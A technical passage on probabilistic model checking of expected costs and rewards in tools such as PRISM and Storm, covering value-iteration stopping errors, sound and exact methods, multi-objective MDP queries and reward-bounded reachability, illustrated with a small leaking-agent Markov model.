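By default, PRISM stops when no state's value has changed by more than a relative 10⁻⁶ since the previous round. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the same default for Storm 1.6.2. On the discrete agent, this rule ends the computation after about 120 rounds, when the result for `F "done"` is about 10⁻⁵ too low. That error is ten times the threshold but still harmless.

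Now take a service that costs 1 per step and shuts down with probability p = 10⁻⁷ after each step. It runs for 10 million steps on average, so its expected total cost is 10 million. After k rounds, value iteration has reached

x_k = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p

and the next round adds (1 − p)ᵏ. The relative change falls below 10⁻⁶ once (1 − p)ᵏ is down to 10/11. This takes about 953,000 rounds, and the result is about 909,000. A property that caps the expected cost at one million would pass, although the true cost is ten times the cap.

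For a general threshold ε, the result is too low by a fraction ε/(ε + p). At ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.1% for an exit probability p of 10⁻³, 9% for 10⁻⁵ and 50% for 10⁻⁶. The error can be large when cost accumulates slowly, because the rule tests only the size of the next increment, and a small increment may be followed by millions more. Tightening the threshold reduces the error, but getting within 1% of the true value in this example requires a threshold of about 10⁻⁹ and 46 million rounds.

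With its default settings, PRISM stops with an error after 10,000 rounds, when the estimate is only about 9,995, so it would not return 909,000. The obvious response is to raise the cap with `-maxiters`, but a user who raises it to a few million gets the wrong value of 909,000 without any warning. The cap also doesn't help if the user switches to an absolute threshold. With a cost of 10⁻⁷ per step, the true total is 1, but the first round changes the value by only 10⁻⁷, so the iteration stops immediately and reports 10⁻⁷.

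When the one-state service is modelled as a DTMC, the Jacobi method divides by the exit probability and finds the answer in one round. The problem returns if the service alternates between two states, because neither state's equation then contains its own value.

These examples are artificial, but *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem also affects practical benchmarks for MDPs. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) discusses several threats to the validity of model-checking results and puts this one first, since the result can be arbitrarily far off whatever the threshold.

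### Methods that bound the error

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above, and stops when the two results are close together. The true value lies between them, so the gap bounds the error. For rewards, the method first needs an upper bound to start from. If the system reaches its target from every state within n steps with probability at least p, a crude upper bound on the expected reward is n·r/p, where r is the largest reward of any step. Suppose that the run from above starts at 20 million for the slow service. After 953,000 rounds the interval still extends from about 0.9 million to 19.1 million, so the lower end can't be taken as the answer. Closing the gap to a relative 10⁻⁶ takes about 145 million rounds.

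Sound value iteration needs no starting bound. Alongside x_k(s), the expected reward in the first k steps, it computes y_k(s), the probability that the system has not reached the target after k steps. In a Markov chain, the largest value of x_k(s)/(1 − y_k(s)) over all states is an upper bound on every state's expected reward, and the smallest is a lower bound. In the slow service, one round gives x₁ = 1 and 1 − y₁ = 10⁻⁷, so both bounds are exactly 10 million. In larger models, the ratio differs between states, so one round leaves a gap between the bounds.

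Optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and tests it with further updates. If an update doesn't increase the value of any state, the guess is an upper bound. For the slow service, an update turns a guess y into 1 + (1 − 10⁻⁷)·y, which is at most y only if y is at least 10 million, so a guess just above 909,000 fails and the iteration continues.

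All of these methods can still have rounding errors, because ordinary floating-point numbers cannot represent values such as 1/10 exactly and small errors accumulate over many iterations. Hensel and colleagues describe two exact alternatives in Storm. Policy iteration with Gaussian elimination on fractions solves the equations for one policy, improves the policy and repeats until nothing changes. Rational search rounds an approximate solution to nearby simple fractions, checks whether they satisfy the equations exactly and raises the precision if they do not. The fractions can become very long, and exact arithmetic cannot handle time limits in CTMCs, which involve exponentials. PRISM's `-exact` switch also covers reachability rewards, but only on relatively small models.

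Linear programming has no stopping rule of this kind either. For a maximum expected reward, the solver minimises the sum of the x(s) subject to x(s) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′)·x(s′) for every action. PRISM added this method to its explicit engine in version 4.11. The method can be slow. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) calls linear programming "quite slow in practice" for long-run averages, despite its polynomial running time, and develops value iteration as an alternative. A floating-point solver can also return a slightly wrong solution.

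### Certificates and verified code

A sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. Kohlen and colleagues report that interval iteration for expected rewards in mcsta, another model checker, diverges on some inputs. They also found that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration omits a detail that matters on only 1 of 78 benchmark models.

One response is to check each answer separately. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) defines certificates, which are small proofs that a simple program can check. In a Markov chain, a certificate for an upper bound gives each state a value x(s) and a rank. The checker confirms that one round of value iteration raises no value, and that every state with a finite value has a path to the target no longer than its rank.

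For the agent, the values 1.5 for `work`, 2.5 for `leak` and 0 for `done` certify that the expected number of leaks is at most 1.5. An update gives 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.45 for `work` and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 for `leak`, so neither value increases. The states' ranks are 1, 2 and 0. In the model with a dead end, the values 1 for `work`, 2 for `leak` and 0 for `stuck` also pass the update test, although the value of F "done" is infinite there. The rank check rejects them because `stuck` has no path to `done`.

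The certificates work for every finite MDP, including those in which a run may miss the target. The group proved their soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated a verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates, and checking these helped them find bugs in their implementation. Plain interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding. They fixed this by rounding every operation in the safe direction and mixing each new value with the old one. With these changes or exact policy iteration, Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances.

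Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as ordinary exact policy iteration and 1.5 to 4 times as long as interval iteration. It usually finished within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out after 15 minutes for models with more than 10 million. The proof covers only the certificate checker. Nobody has verified the step that turns a PRISM program into states and transitions, so a bug there could produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

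Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the algorithm itself, from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code with floating-point arithmetic, and built the code into mcsta. The verified code is competitive in speed with unverified tools. So far it computes only probabilities of reaching a target, not expected rewards.

### Engines and model sizes

Every method, sound or not, has to fit the model into memory. Twenty independent copies of the three-state agent have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint states. The engines in PRISM and Storm differ mainly in how they store the model.

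PRISM's *Computation engines* describes four general-purpose engines. The explicit engine lists each state and transition, so its memory use grows predictably with their number. The MTBDD engine stores the transition matrix as a decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated parts of the matrix, which greatly compresses regular models. The sparse engine builds the model as a diagram but converts it to a list of non-zero matrix entries for the calculation. The hybrid engine, PRISM's default, keeps the matrix as a diagram and the values in an ordinary array.

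PRISM's FAQ gives the hybrid engine's normal limit as 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC, whereas the MTBDD engine has been used on case studies with 10¹⁰ or 10¹¹ states. The hybrid engine needs two to four arrays of eight bytes per state, or 1.6 to 3.2 gigabytes for 10⁸ states. MTBDDs work poorly when the model or the solution contains many different numbers. Expected costs tend to differ from state to state, so the MTBDD engine's largest figures are a poor guide to what is feasible for reward queries.

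Storm names its engines slightly differently. Its main engine, sparse, builds an explicit model directly, and its hybrid engine corresponds to PRISM's sparse engine. Storm's *Engines* also describes an engine that explores only the most relevant states and another that can analyse infinite models by merging states and refining the result, but neither handles expected rewards. Bisimulation minimisation, which merges states with equivalent behaviour, is more useful here. If only the total number of leaks matters, the twenty agents are interchangeable, so the model only needs to track how many agents are in each state, which reduces it from 3.5 billion states to 231.

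The QComp competitions compare tools on a common set of 100 problems. Hensel and colleagues, who develop Storm, report that in 2019 Storm supported 96 of the problems, mcsta 86, EPMC 63 and PRISM 58. On the 43 that all four supported, Storm and PRISM were very close with default settings, and Storm was clearly faster when the developers could choose settings for each problem. The 2020 competition had separate tracks for different standards of correctness, and Storm was the only participant with algorithms for all of them.

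In their own test of Storm 1.6.2 on 96 of these problems, the group counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than a relative 10⁻³:

| Storm setting | Correct | Wrong | Out of time or memory | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (sparse) | 73 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Sound methods | 73 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Exact arithmetic | 43 | 0 | 39 | 14 |
| Automatic choice of engine | 84 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

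The test problems include probabilities as well as rewards. With default settings, about 5% of the answers were wrong, even though the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶ was a thousand times stricter than the accuracy the test required. The sound methods solved as many problems, often with negligible extra time, so there is little reason not to use them. Exact arithmetic gave no wrong answers but solved far fewer problems.

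### Estimating rewards from simulated runs

Statistical model checking simulates many runs and averages their rewards instead of building the model. Its memory use therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, but the result is an estimate with a confidence level. PRISM includes a simulation engine, while the 2020 description of Storm lists simulation as unsupported.

The number of runs needed to estimate a probability is easy to calculate because each run counts as 0 or 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 runs are enough to come within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, however large the model is. No single number of runs is enough for every expected reward, because a rare run can have an extremely large reward. For example, if an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking a database of a million records, this adds 10 to the expected number of leaked records,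 yet a sample of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing the leak.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that many tools use statistical methods that give incorrect results more often than their stated confidence levels allow. For rewards, it recommends the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of the whole observed distribution. With 18,400 runs, the true probability of staying below any given reward is within 0.01 of the observed share, with 95% confidence. To get an upper bound on the mean, the method moves 1% of the probability to the largest possible reward. If that reward is 1,000, the bound is up to 10 above the observed mean.

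The method therefore needs a limit on the reward of a single run. For C≤t, t times the largest reward per step is such a limit. For F "done" there may be no limit, because a job can take any length of time. Budde and colleagues prove that reachability rewards can be bounded in theory, and propose a weaker guarantee, called limit-PAC, for practical use.

Simulation gives a better estimate for the slow service than the usual stopping rule does, provided every run finishes. A thousand complete runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 3%, but take about ten billion simulated steps. If the simulator cuts runs off at 10,000 steps and counts the reward so far, as it would under PLASMA Lab's convention, the estimate is just under 10,000.

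## What do the operators say when the system can choose its actions?

In the models so far, chance alone decided what the agent did next. Now let the agent choose between two ways of working. If it acts `fast`, it has the original probabilities of leaking and finishing. If it acts `careful`, it never leaks, but it finishes with a probability of only 0.05 per step and otherwise stays in `work`. The model is now an MDP:

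```
mdp

module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = work, 1 = leak, 2 = done
  [fast]    s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [careful] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=0) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [back]    s=1 -> (s'=0);
  []        s=2 -> (s'=2);
endmodule

label "done" = (s=2);

rewards "leaks"
  [back] true : 1;
endrewards

rewards "steps"
  [fast] true : 1;
  [careful] true : 1;
  [back] true : 1;
endrewards
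```

The reward for a leak is now attached to the action `back`, which ends the leak, instead of the state `leak`. The total number of leaks per job stays the same.

### The smallest and largest expected reward

The queries `Rmin=?` and `Rmax=?` cover every policy, including those that choose at random or take the whole history of the run into account. For a reachability reward, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give one optimality equation per state. If r_A(s, a) is the reward for choosing action a in state s, the equations for the minimum are:

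- x_s = 0 if s satisfies φ
- x_s = r_S(s) + min over actions a of [ r_A(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · x_{s′} ] otherwise

The equations for the maximum have max in place of min. For the least expected number of leaks, x_leak = 1 + x_work and

x_work = min(0.8·x_work + 0.1·x_leak, 0.95·x_work)

The only solution has x_work = 0, and the agent achieves it by always acting `careful`. With max, the solution is 1, from always acting `fast`. The same method gives the expected number of steps:

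| Reward until `done` | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| leaks | 0 (`careful`) | 1 (`fast`) |
| steps | 11 (`fast`) | 20 (`careful`) |

A bound without "min" or "max" holds only if every policy satisfies it. PRISM therefore compares an upper bound with the maximum, which makes `R{"leaks"}<=0.5 [ F "done" ]` false. The minimum is 0, so some policy stays within the bound, but another may exceed it.

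Whether the minimum or the maximum matters depends on what the choices represent. According to PRISM's manual, they can be decisions to optimise, or they can represent an unknown scheduler or environment. A designer who can set the agent's policy needs the minimum, and the tool can also return a policy that achieves it. If nobody knows how the agent will choose, only the maximum gives a guarantee. The difference between the minimum and maximum can be small. Volk and colleagues found that the expected length of a game of First Orchard, a board game, is between 20.88 and 22.34 rounds, whatever the players do.

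A policy that is best for one measure may do badly on another. Volk and colleagues fixed the policy with the highest chance of winning and used the induced Markov chain to compute the probability of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. It was 0.773, while the best policy for this goal reaches 0.912.

### End components

An end component is a set of states, with at least one action chosen for each, that a policy can stay in forever. The chosen actions never lead out of the set, and they make every state in it reachable from every other. In the two-action agent, the only end component is `done` with its loop.

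Suppose the agent can also `wait`, which takes one step and leaves it in `work`. The state `work` with the action `wait` is now an end component, and the maximum expected number of steps is infinite. The maximum of `R{"leaks"} [ F "done" ]` is infinite too, although no policy leaks more than once per job on average. This is because a policy can now wait forever, and PRISM assigns infinite reward to runs that never reach the target.

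The total reward C has no target, so its maximum for leaks is still 1. The maximum of C is infinite exactly when some policy can reach an end component that contains a positive reward. This happens if `done` restarts the job, because the agent can then act `fast` forever. A low minimum for C may come from a policy that never does the job. An agent that waits forever leaks nothing, so the minimum is 0 even for an agent that cannot act `careful`.

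End components without rewards also cause numerical trouble. If the agent can only act `fast` or `wait`, the equation for its least expected number of leaks before `done` is

x = min(0.9·x + 0.1, x)

Every number from 0 to 1 solves the equation. The correct answer is 1, because a policy that finishes the job has to do all the work with `fast`. Value iteration starting from 0 would stay at 0, so a limit of zero leaks would appear achievable. Forejt and colleagues describe the remedy, a transformation from Luca de Alfaro's thesis. It removes end components with only zero rewards before the calculation. Without `wait`, the equation is x = 0.9·x + 0.1, and its only solution is 1.

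### The trade-off between leaks and steps

The two minima in the table, 0 leaks and 11 steps, come from different policies. To find out what a single policy can achieve, let f and c be the expected numbers of `fast` and `careful` steps in a job. Without `wait`, every policy finishes with probability 1, since each step at work ends the job with probability at least 0.05. The job ends exactly once, so

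0.1·f + 0.05·c = 1

The expected number of leaks is L = 0.1·f. Therefore f = 10·L and c = 20 − 20·L. Each leak also takes one step in the state `leak`, so the expected number of steps is

T = f + c + L = 10·L + (20 − 20·L) + L = 20 − 9·L

for any L between 0 and 1. This is the fewest steps possible with L expected leaks, and here it is also the most, because neither action wastes time. If the agent could also `wait`, some policies would take longer for the same L.

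The Pareto curve of this model is the line from 20 steps with no leaks to 11 steps with one leak. Along this line, a policy can reduce one quantity only by increasing the other. Avoiding one leak takes nine more steps, so an agent that averages half a leak per job needs 15.5 steps on average.

### Queries with several objectives

PRISM writes questions about one policy and several measures with the keyword `multi`. PRISM's *Multi-objective properties* describes three forms:

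| Form | Query for the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Achievability | `multi(R{"leaks"}<=0.5 [ C ], R{"steps"}<=16 [ C ])` | true |
| Numerical | `multi(R{"steps"}min=? [ C ], R{"leaks"}<=0.5 [ C ])` | 15.5 |
| Pareto | `multi(R{"steps"}min=? [ C ], R{"leaks"}min=? [ C ])` | the line from (20, 0) to (11, 1) |

An achievability query is true if at least one policy meets all the bounds, whereas a bound on its own is true only if every policy meets it. For example, `R{"leaks"}<=0.5 [ C ]` is false on its own because `fast` violates it, but it can be part of a true `multi` query.

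A modeller may also want a guarantee that holds for every policy. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this a verification query in *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*. If every policy must meet two bounds, the tool can check each bound separately. It is harder to check that every policy meets at least one of them. For example, every policy of the agent either has at most 0.5 expected leaks or takes at most 16 expected steps, although neither bound holds for every policy. The tool verifies this by searching for a policy that violates both bounds and finding none.

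The numerical form is the same problem as a constrained MDP, which researchers in operations research and reinforcement learning use to minimise one expected cost while keeping others below fixed limits. Many of their problems use discounted totals, but Forejt and colleagues use undiscounted ones because discounting distorts measures such as the expected time to completion. The language Forejt and colleagues use also allows bounds on the probability of temporal properties but, unlike PCTL, does not allow these bounds to be nested. This restriction matters because it is undecidable whether a single policy exists that makes an arbitrary PCTL formula true.

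PRISM places some restrictions on the rewards in a `multi` query. It accepts transition rewards but not state rewards, which is why the model above attaches its rewards to actions. In an MDP a modeller can usually work around this by adding a state's reward to every action available there. PRISM also uses C in these queries in place of F, so rewards after the job count and a policy need not finish. For an agent that can `wait`, a sensible query has to require completion:

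`multi(R{"leaks"}min=? [ C ], P>=1 [ F "done" ])`

Infinite rewards need special care when a query has several objectives. Forejt and colleagues give an example in which the first choice leads either to a loop that earns a reward of 1 per step or to a safe loop that earns nothing. A policy that enters the reward loop with a probability of one in a billion has an infinite expected reward and remains safe with probability 0.999999999. It therefore satisfies any lower bound on the reward, even when the query also requires a probability of safety very close to 1. To exclude such results, they require every reward that the query maximises or bounds from below to have a finite maximum over the policies that meet the query's probability bounds. The check includes a search for end components with positive rewards.

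### Linear programs and weighted sums

Forejt and colleagues answer these queries with a linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of times that the policy takes each action. For the agent with at most half a leak, it is:

- minimise y_fast + y_careful + y_back
- subject to y_fast + y_careful = 1 + 0.8·y_fast + 0.95·y_careful + y_back
- y_back = 0.1·y_fast
- y_back ≤ 0.5
- all variables ≥ 0

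The two equations balance departures and arrivals, first for `work` and then for `leak`. The 1 stands for the start of the job. The solution is 5 fast steps, 10 careful steps and 0.5 leaks. Since 5 of the 15 steps at `work` are fast, the resulting policy is to choose `fast` with probability 1/3 whenever the agent is at `work`.

The group's example is a machine that has to complete two jobs. A fast attempt takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy but fails with probability 0.1, while a slow attempt takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and always succeeds. If the expected energy can be at most 30, the shortest expected time is 49/11, or about 4.45. The controller achieves this by making each attempt at the first job fast with probability 5/6 and doing the second job slowly. The group also computed power-management policies for an IBM disk drive, with limits on the queue length and the number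 of lost requests. Tighter limits required more power.

A later method by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker replaces the linear program with a series of single-objective problems. Quatmann and Katoen (2020) explain and extend it in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*. Each round gives every objective a weight and finds a policy that minimizes the weighted sum of expected rewards. This policy's expected rewards are one achievable point. The round also rules out every point with a smaller weighted sum.

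For the agent, the first round minimises steps alone and finds 11 steps with one leak. The second minimises leaks alone and finds 20 steps with none. A policy that tosses a biased coin at the start to choose which of these two policies to follow for the whole job can reach any point on the line between them. The third round weights each step by 1 and each leak by 9, which gives every point on this line a weighted sum of 20. No policy has a smaller sum, so none lies below the line and the search ends.

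The weights also show why a fixed penalty per leak is a poor substitute for a limit. If the penalty equals eight steps, the best policy is to always choose `fast`. If it equals ten, the best policy is to always choose `careful`. At exactly nine, all policies are equally good, so no penalty singles out the policies that average half a leak.

PRISM offers both methods and uses value iteration for the weighted problems by default. Its linear programs support neither Pareto queries nor time limits. All `multi` queries run in the sparse engine and return values only for a single initial state. They cannot use interval iteration, so the weak stopping rule of ordinary value iteration remains a risk. Arnd Hartmanns, Tim Quatmann and Mark van Wijk address this risk in *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026). According to RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal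 Methods 2026*, their tools approximate the answer from above and below until the two results converge. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) extends multi-objective model checking with constrained convex optimisation of total rewards.

### When a policy needs randomness or memory

For a single reachability reward, some optimal policy makes the same choice every time it reaches a given state. The agent has only two such policies, always `fast` and always `careful`. With a limit of 0.5 leaks, only always `careful` is allowed, and it takes 20 steps. Acting `fast` with probability 1/3 reduces this to 15.5 steps.

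The agent can use memory here instead of a random choice. Suppose it acts `fast` until its first leak and `careful` from then on. It leaks with probability 1/2 and never more than once, so it too averages 0.5 leaks and 15.5 steps. Expected rewards therefore can't be used to tell the two policies apart, even though the randomised one can leak many times in one job.

Sometimes a policy needs memory even with one objective, for example when the query has a time limit. If the state `leak` has a reward of 1, `Rmax=? [ I=3 ]` computes the highest possible probability that the agent is in `leak` at time 3. Always choosing `fast` gives 0.074. Choosing `careful` twice and then `fast` gives the maximum, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.090. This policy needs memory of the elapsed time because it chooses different actions in the same state.

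Meeting bounds on temporal properties can require both randomness and memory. One example in Forejt and colleagues' tutorial has two actions, b1 and b2. The policy must take b1 at some point with probability at least 0.6, and take only b2 forever with probability at least 0.3. Their solution picks b1 with probability 3/7 and b2 with probability 4/7 until the system leaves its first state. If the system returns to that state, the policy never picks b1 there.

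### Long-run averages together with totals

Some decisions involve a one-off cost and a lasting benefit. In Quatmann and Katoen's example of two groups of workstations, a controller can buy repair units to increase the long-run average number of working machines. The spending on repair units is a total cost. They found no earlier method that handled total costs and long-run averages together.

The method finds end components in which the total costs are all zero, since staying in any other end component forever would accumulate infinite cost. It calculates the best long-run average in each and then merges the component into one state. The new state has an extra action, "stay here forever", which gives a one-time reward equal to that average. The result is a problem with only total rewards, which the weighted-sum method can solve.

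The two built this into Storm and compared it with MultiGain, an extension of PRISM that uses linear programming for long-run averages. They used ten case studies in three sizes each, with limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes. These are some of the results for Pareto queries about long-run averages:

| Benchmark | States | Objectives | Storm | MultiGain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mut`, size 3 | 30,000 | 2 | 3.7 s | 859 s |
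| `phi`, size 5 | 90,000 | 2 | 24.5 s | out of time |
| `mut`, size 5 | 10 million | 2 | 3,197 s | out of memory |
| `csn`, size 4 | 945 | 4 | 109 s | unsupported |
| `csn`, size 5 | 4,833 | 5 | out of time | unsupported |

MultiGain supported 12 of the 30 instances and solved 5 of them. Storm solved 11 of those 12 and 25 of all 30. According to its log files, MultiGain spent most of its time on linear programs, so Storm's iterative method probably explains the difference. On the 21 instances that mixed long-run averages with other objectives, Storm ran out of time once.

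The last two rows show that extra objectives can require more computation than extra states. Quatmann and Katoen attribute part of this to their simple implementation of the geometry. Storm's version also did not support linear temporal logic in these queries, though PRISM's does.

### Hidden information and opponents

All these results assume that the agent can observe the full state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it observes only some features of the state and must choose actions based on the history of its observations. Finding the optimal value is undecidable in general, so Storm computes lower and upper bounds by exploring beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible states. Volk and colleagues tested this on a version of First Orchard in which someone steals fruit before the game and the players cannot see how much remains on each tree. The players' best chance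 of winning is 0.6599, compared with 0.6657 with full observation. For a harm such as leaks, a maximum computed with full observation is still a valid upper bound, because hiding information only removes policies. The minimum may be too low, since the agent may not know enough to follow the policy that achieves it.

In an MDP, a single policy also makes all the choices, even when they belong to opposing parties. Suppose an attacker can probe the agent at any step, and a `careful` step under attack leaks with probability 0.02 and leaves the agent at work with probability 0.93. `Rmin` is 0, because under the minimising policy the attacker cooperates and never probes. `Rmax` is 1, because under the maximising policy the agent helps the attacker by acting `fast`. In a game where the agent minimises leaks and the attacker maximises them, the agent acts `careful`, the attacker always probes, and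 the expected number of leaks is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM first released in 2013, analyses such stochastic games. Version 2.0 added multi-objective strategy synthesis, and version 3.0 added games in which players move at the same time. PRISM-games can also treat an MDP as a one-player game, but Quatmann and Katoen found this too slow to compete with Storm and MultiGain.

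## Can a formula limit the cost of a single run, not only the average?

In the original model the agent leaks once per job on average, but the number varies a lot between jobs. A job has at least k leaks with probability (1/2)ᵏ, so one job in 16 has four or more. The average alone gives only an upper bound on this probability. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ is at least k with probability at most μ/k, which here is 1/4. This bound can't be improved without more information, because an agent that leaks four records in a quarter of its jobs and none in the rest also averages one.

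A cap on the expectation can still stand in for a cap on single runs, but it is crude. To guarantee through Markov's inequality that at most one job in 16 has four or more leaks, a modeller would have to require an average of at most 0.25 leaks per job. The agent averages 1, so this test would reject it even though it already meets the one-in-16 limit.

Three policies for the agent that can act `fast` or `careful` all have 0.5 expected leaks and 15.5 expected steps, but the distribution of leaks is different under each. Two of them appeared earlier. One acts `fast` with probability 1/3 at every step at work, and the other, the one-strike policy, acts `fast` until the first leak and `careful` from then on. The third tosses a fair coin at the start of the job and then acts either always `fast` or always `careful`.

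| Policy | Expected leaks | Expected steps | At least 1 leak | At least 2 | At least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 15.5 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| `fast` with probability 1/3 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/81 |
| One strike | 0.5 | 15.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The one-strike policy never leaks more than once in a job, but it leaks in half of all jobs, compared with a quarter under the coin toss. The coin toss is therefore better if a single leak is a disaster, while the one-strike policy is better if the harm comes from repeated leaks. To choose between them, a modeller needs a query about the distribution of the total number of leaks.

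### A reward limit inside the probability operator

The remedy is to move the limit from the R operator into the P operator. Reward-bounded reachability is the probability that a run reaches a target while its accumulated reward stays within a bound. PRCTL writes it as an "until" with two intervals, one for the number of steps and one for the reward:

P≥0.9 [ true U^[0,200]_[0,3] done ]

The formula is true if, with probability at least 0.9, the agent finishes within 200 steps and leaks at most three times before finishing. The original agent satisfies it, because the probability is almost exactly 15/16 (the agent practically never needs more than 200 steps). If the required probability were 1 instead of 0.9, the formula would limit essentially every run, and it would be false for this agent.

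The reward interval can also have a lower bound. *A Markov Reward Model Checker* (Katoen, Khattri and Zapreev) gives the example P≥0.3 (a U^≤3_(23,∞) b), which requires a probability of at least 0.3 that the system reaches a b-state within three steps, passing only through a-states on the way and accumulating a cost of more than 23.

Their tool, MRMC, checks such formulas directly. Katoen, Zapreev and colleagues (2011), in *The ins and outs of the probabilistic model checker MRMC*, demonstrate it on a dice game. A player keeps rolling a biased four-sided die, which shows 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, and each roll earns its face value. A 1 loses the game. A 4 wins it, provided that the accumulated gain is between 5 and 50. The model alternates between tossing and showing the result, so 100 tosses take 199 steps, and the question whether the player wins within 100 tosses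 with a probability above one half becomes

`P>0.5[ !loss U[0,199][5,50] goal]`

MRMC returns about 0.065 for the start of the game, so the answer is no. Without the reward interval, the player would win with probability 0.2, since only a 1 or a 4 could end the game. With the interval, early 4s don't count, and a player who has to keep rolling may well roll a 1 first.

A failed formula of this kind can have two causes. If the agent can get stuck, as in the version with a dead end, the probability of finishing with at most three leaks drops from 0.938 to about 0.862. But only about 5% of jobs have four or more leaks. The other 9% or so stay within the limit and never finish. A modeller who cares about the harm alone, whether or not the job ends, should bound the bad event instead:

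P≤0.1 [ true U^[0,∞)_[4,∞) true ]

This formula holds if the probability that the total number of leaks ever reaches four is at most 0.1. It holds for the agent with a dead end, even though that agent's expected number of leaks until `done` is infinite.

### Time and money in continuous time

CSRL has the same operator, with real time in place of steps. It also has a duality that swaps time and reward, which turns some budget questions into ordinary deadline questions. Suppose the continuous agent costs €2 per hour to run while it is working and €4 per hour during a leak. The average job then costs €22, and the budget question is how likely a single job is to cost at most €50.

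Dividing each state's rates by its cost per hour gives a second chain in which time is measured in euros instead of hours. In `work`, the rates of leaking and finishing both change from 0.1 per hour to 0.05 per euro. In `leak`, the rate of returning to work changes from 2 per hour to 0.5 per euro. The probability that this chain reaches `done` within 50 euros is about 0.896. Any tool that can check a time limit in a CTMC can compute this probability.

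The trick needs a positive reward in every state. It fails for the hours spent leaking, because that reward is zero while the agent is at work and the trick would divide by zero. It also doesn't help much when a formula limits both time and money, because it only swaps the two limits. MRMC has two algorithms for such formulas. One divides time and reward into small units. The other uses uniformisation and adds up the probabilities of individual paths, leaving out the very unlikely ones.

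Continuous-time models are even harder to analyse when they include choices. Fu (2013), in *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, found only one prominent earlier result, a version of the same duality. It required all costs to be positive, allowed only one type of cost besides time, and had no approximation algorithm for the case where both are limited. Fu gives an approximation algorithm that handles several types of cost and has an error bound. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the reciprocal of the permitted error, but exponential in the number of cost types.

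### Unfolding

In discrete time, the traditional method is unfolding: put the accumulated reward into the state, then ask an ordinary reachability question. For the two-action agent this takes one more module in PRISM's language:

```
module counter
  n : [0..4] init 0;   // leaks so far; 4 means "four or more"
  [back] true -> (n'=min(n+1,4));
endmodule
```

The new module shares the action `back` with the agent, so both move together and `n` goes up at the end of every leak. The query `Pmin=? [ F ("done" & n<=3) ]` now returns 15/16, a lower bound on the probability under every policy, and `Pmax=? [ F n=4 ]` returns 1/16. This method doesn't need a reward operator, so it works in any tool with a P operator.

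Adding a counter for the accumulated cost makes the model larger. The agent's model grows from 3 states to 15, which is no problem. But if a medical file counts as 50 units of damage, an address as 1, and the limit is 10,000, the model can become about 10,000 times larger. A second limit, such as one on the number of steps, needs a second counter, and the two growth factors multiply.

Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, measured the effect of unfolding on five case studies from the literature. One was a network protocol in which stations wait for a random time after a collision. Its smallest version has 13,000 states, but 31.2 million when unfolded up to a deadline of 2,941 time units. The unfolded model took 276 seconds just to build. The larger versions of most of the case studies did not finish building within half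 an hour.

### Solving one budget at a time

The counter can only go up, and this makes the large model unnecessary. Let w_i be the probability that the agent, now at work and always acting `fast`, finishes with at most i more leaks. A leak uses up one unit of the budget and leaves the agent at work with i − 1, so

w_i = 0.8·w_i + 0.1·w_{i−1} + 0.1

with w_{−1} = 0. This simplifies to w_i = (1 + w_{i−1})/2, and the values are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16 for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each budget is a problem on the original small model. It needs the solution for the budget below it and nothing earlier, so the tool can overwrite old results as it goes.

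Hahn and Hartmanns implemented three algorithms based on this idea in mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset. Modified value iteration follows the method above and runs an ordinary value iteration for each budget. The other two first compress the model so that each remaining transition earns exactly one unit of reward, so a limit on reward becomes a limit on steps. Scheduler enumeration does this by listing the memoryless policies that the system could follow between one unit of reward and the next, and turning each into a single transition. State elimination removes the states in between one by one but keeps the choices available in them.

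They ran the experiments on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes. These are four of the larger instances:

| Model | Reward limit | States, unfolded | States, original | Modified value iteration | Scheduler enumeration | State elimination |
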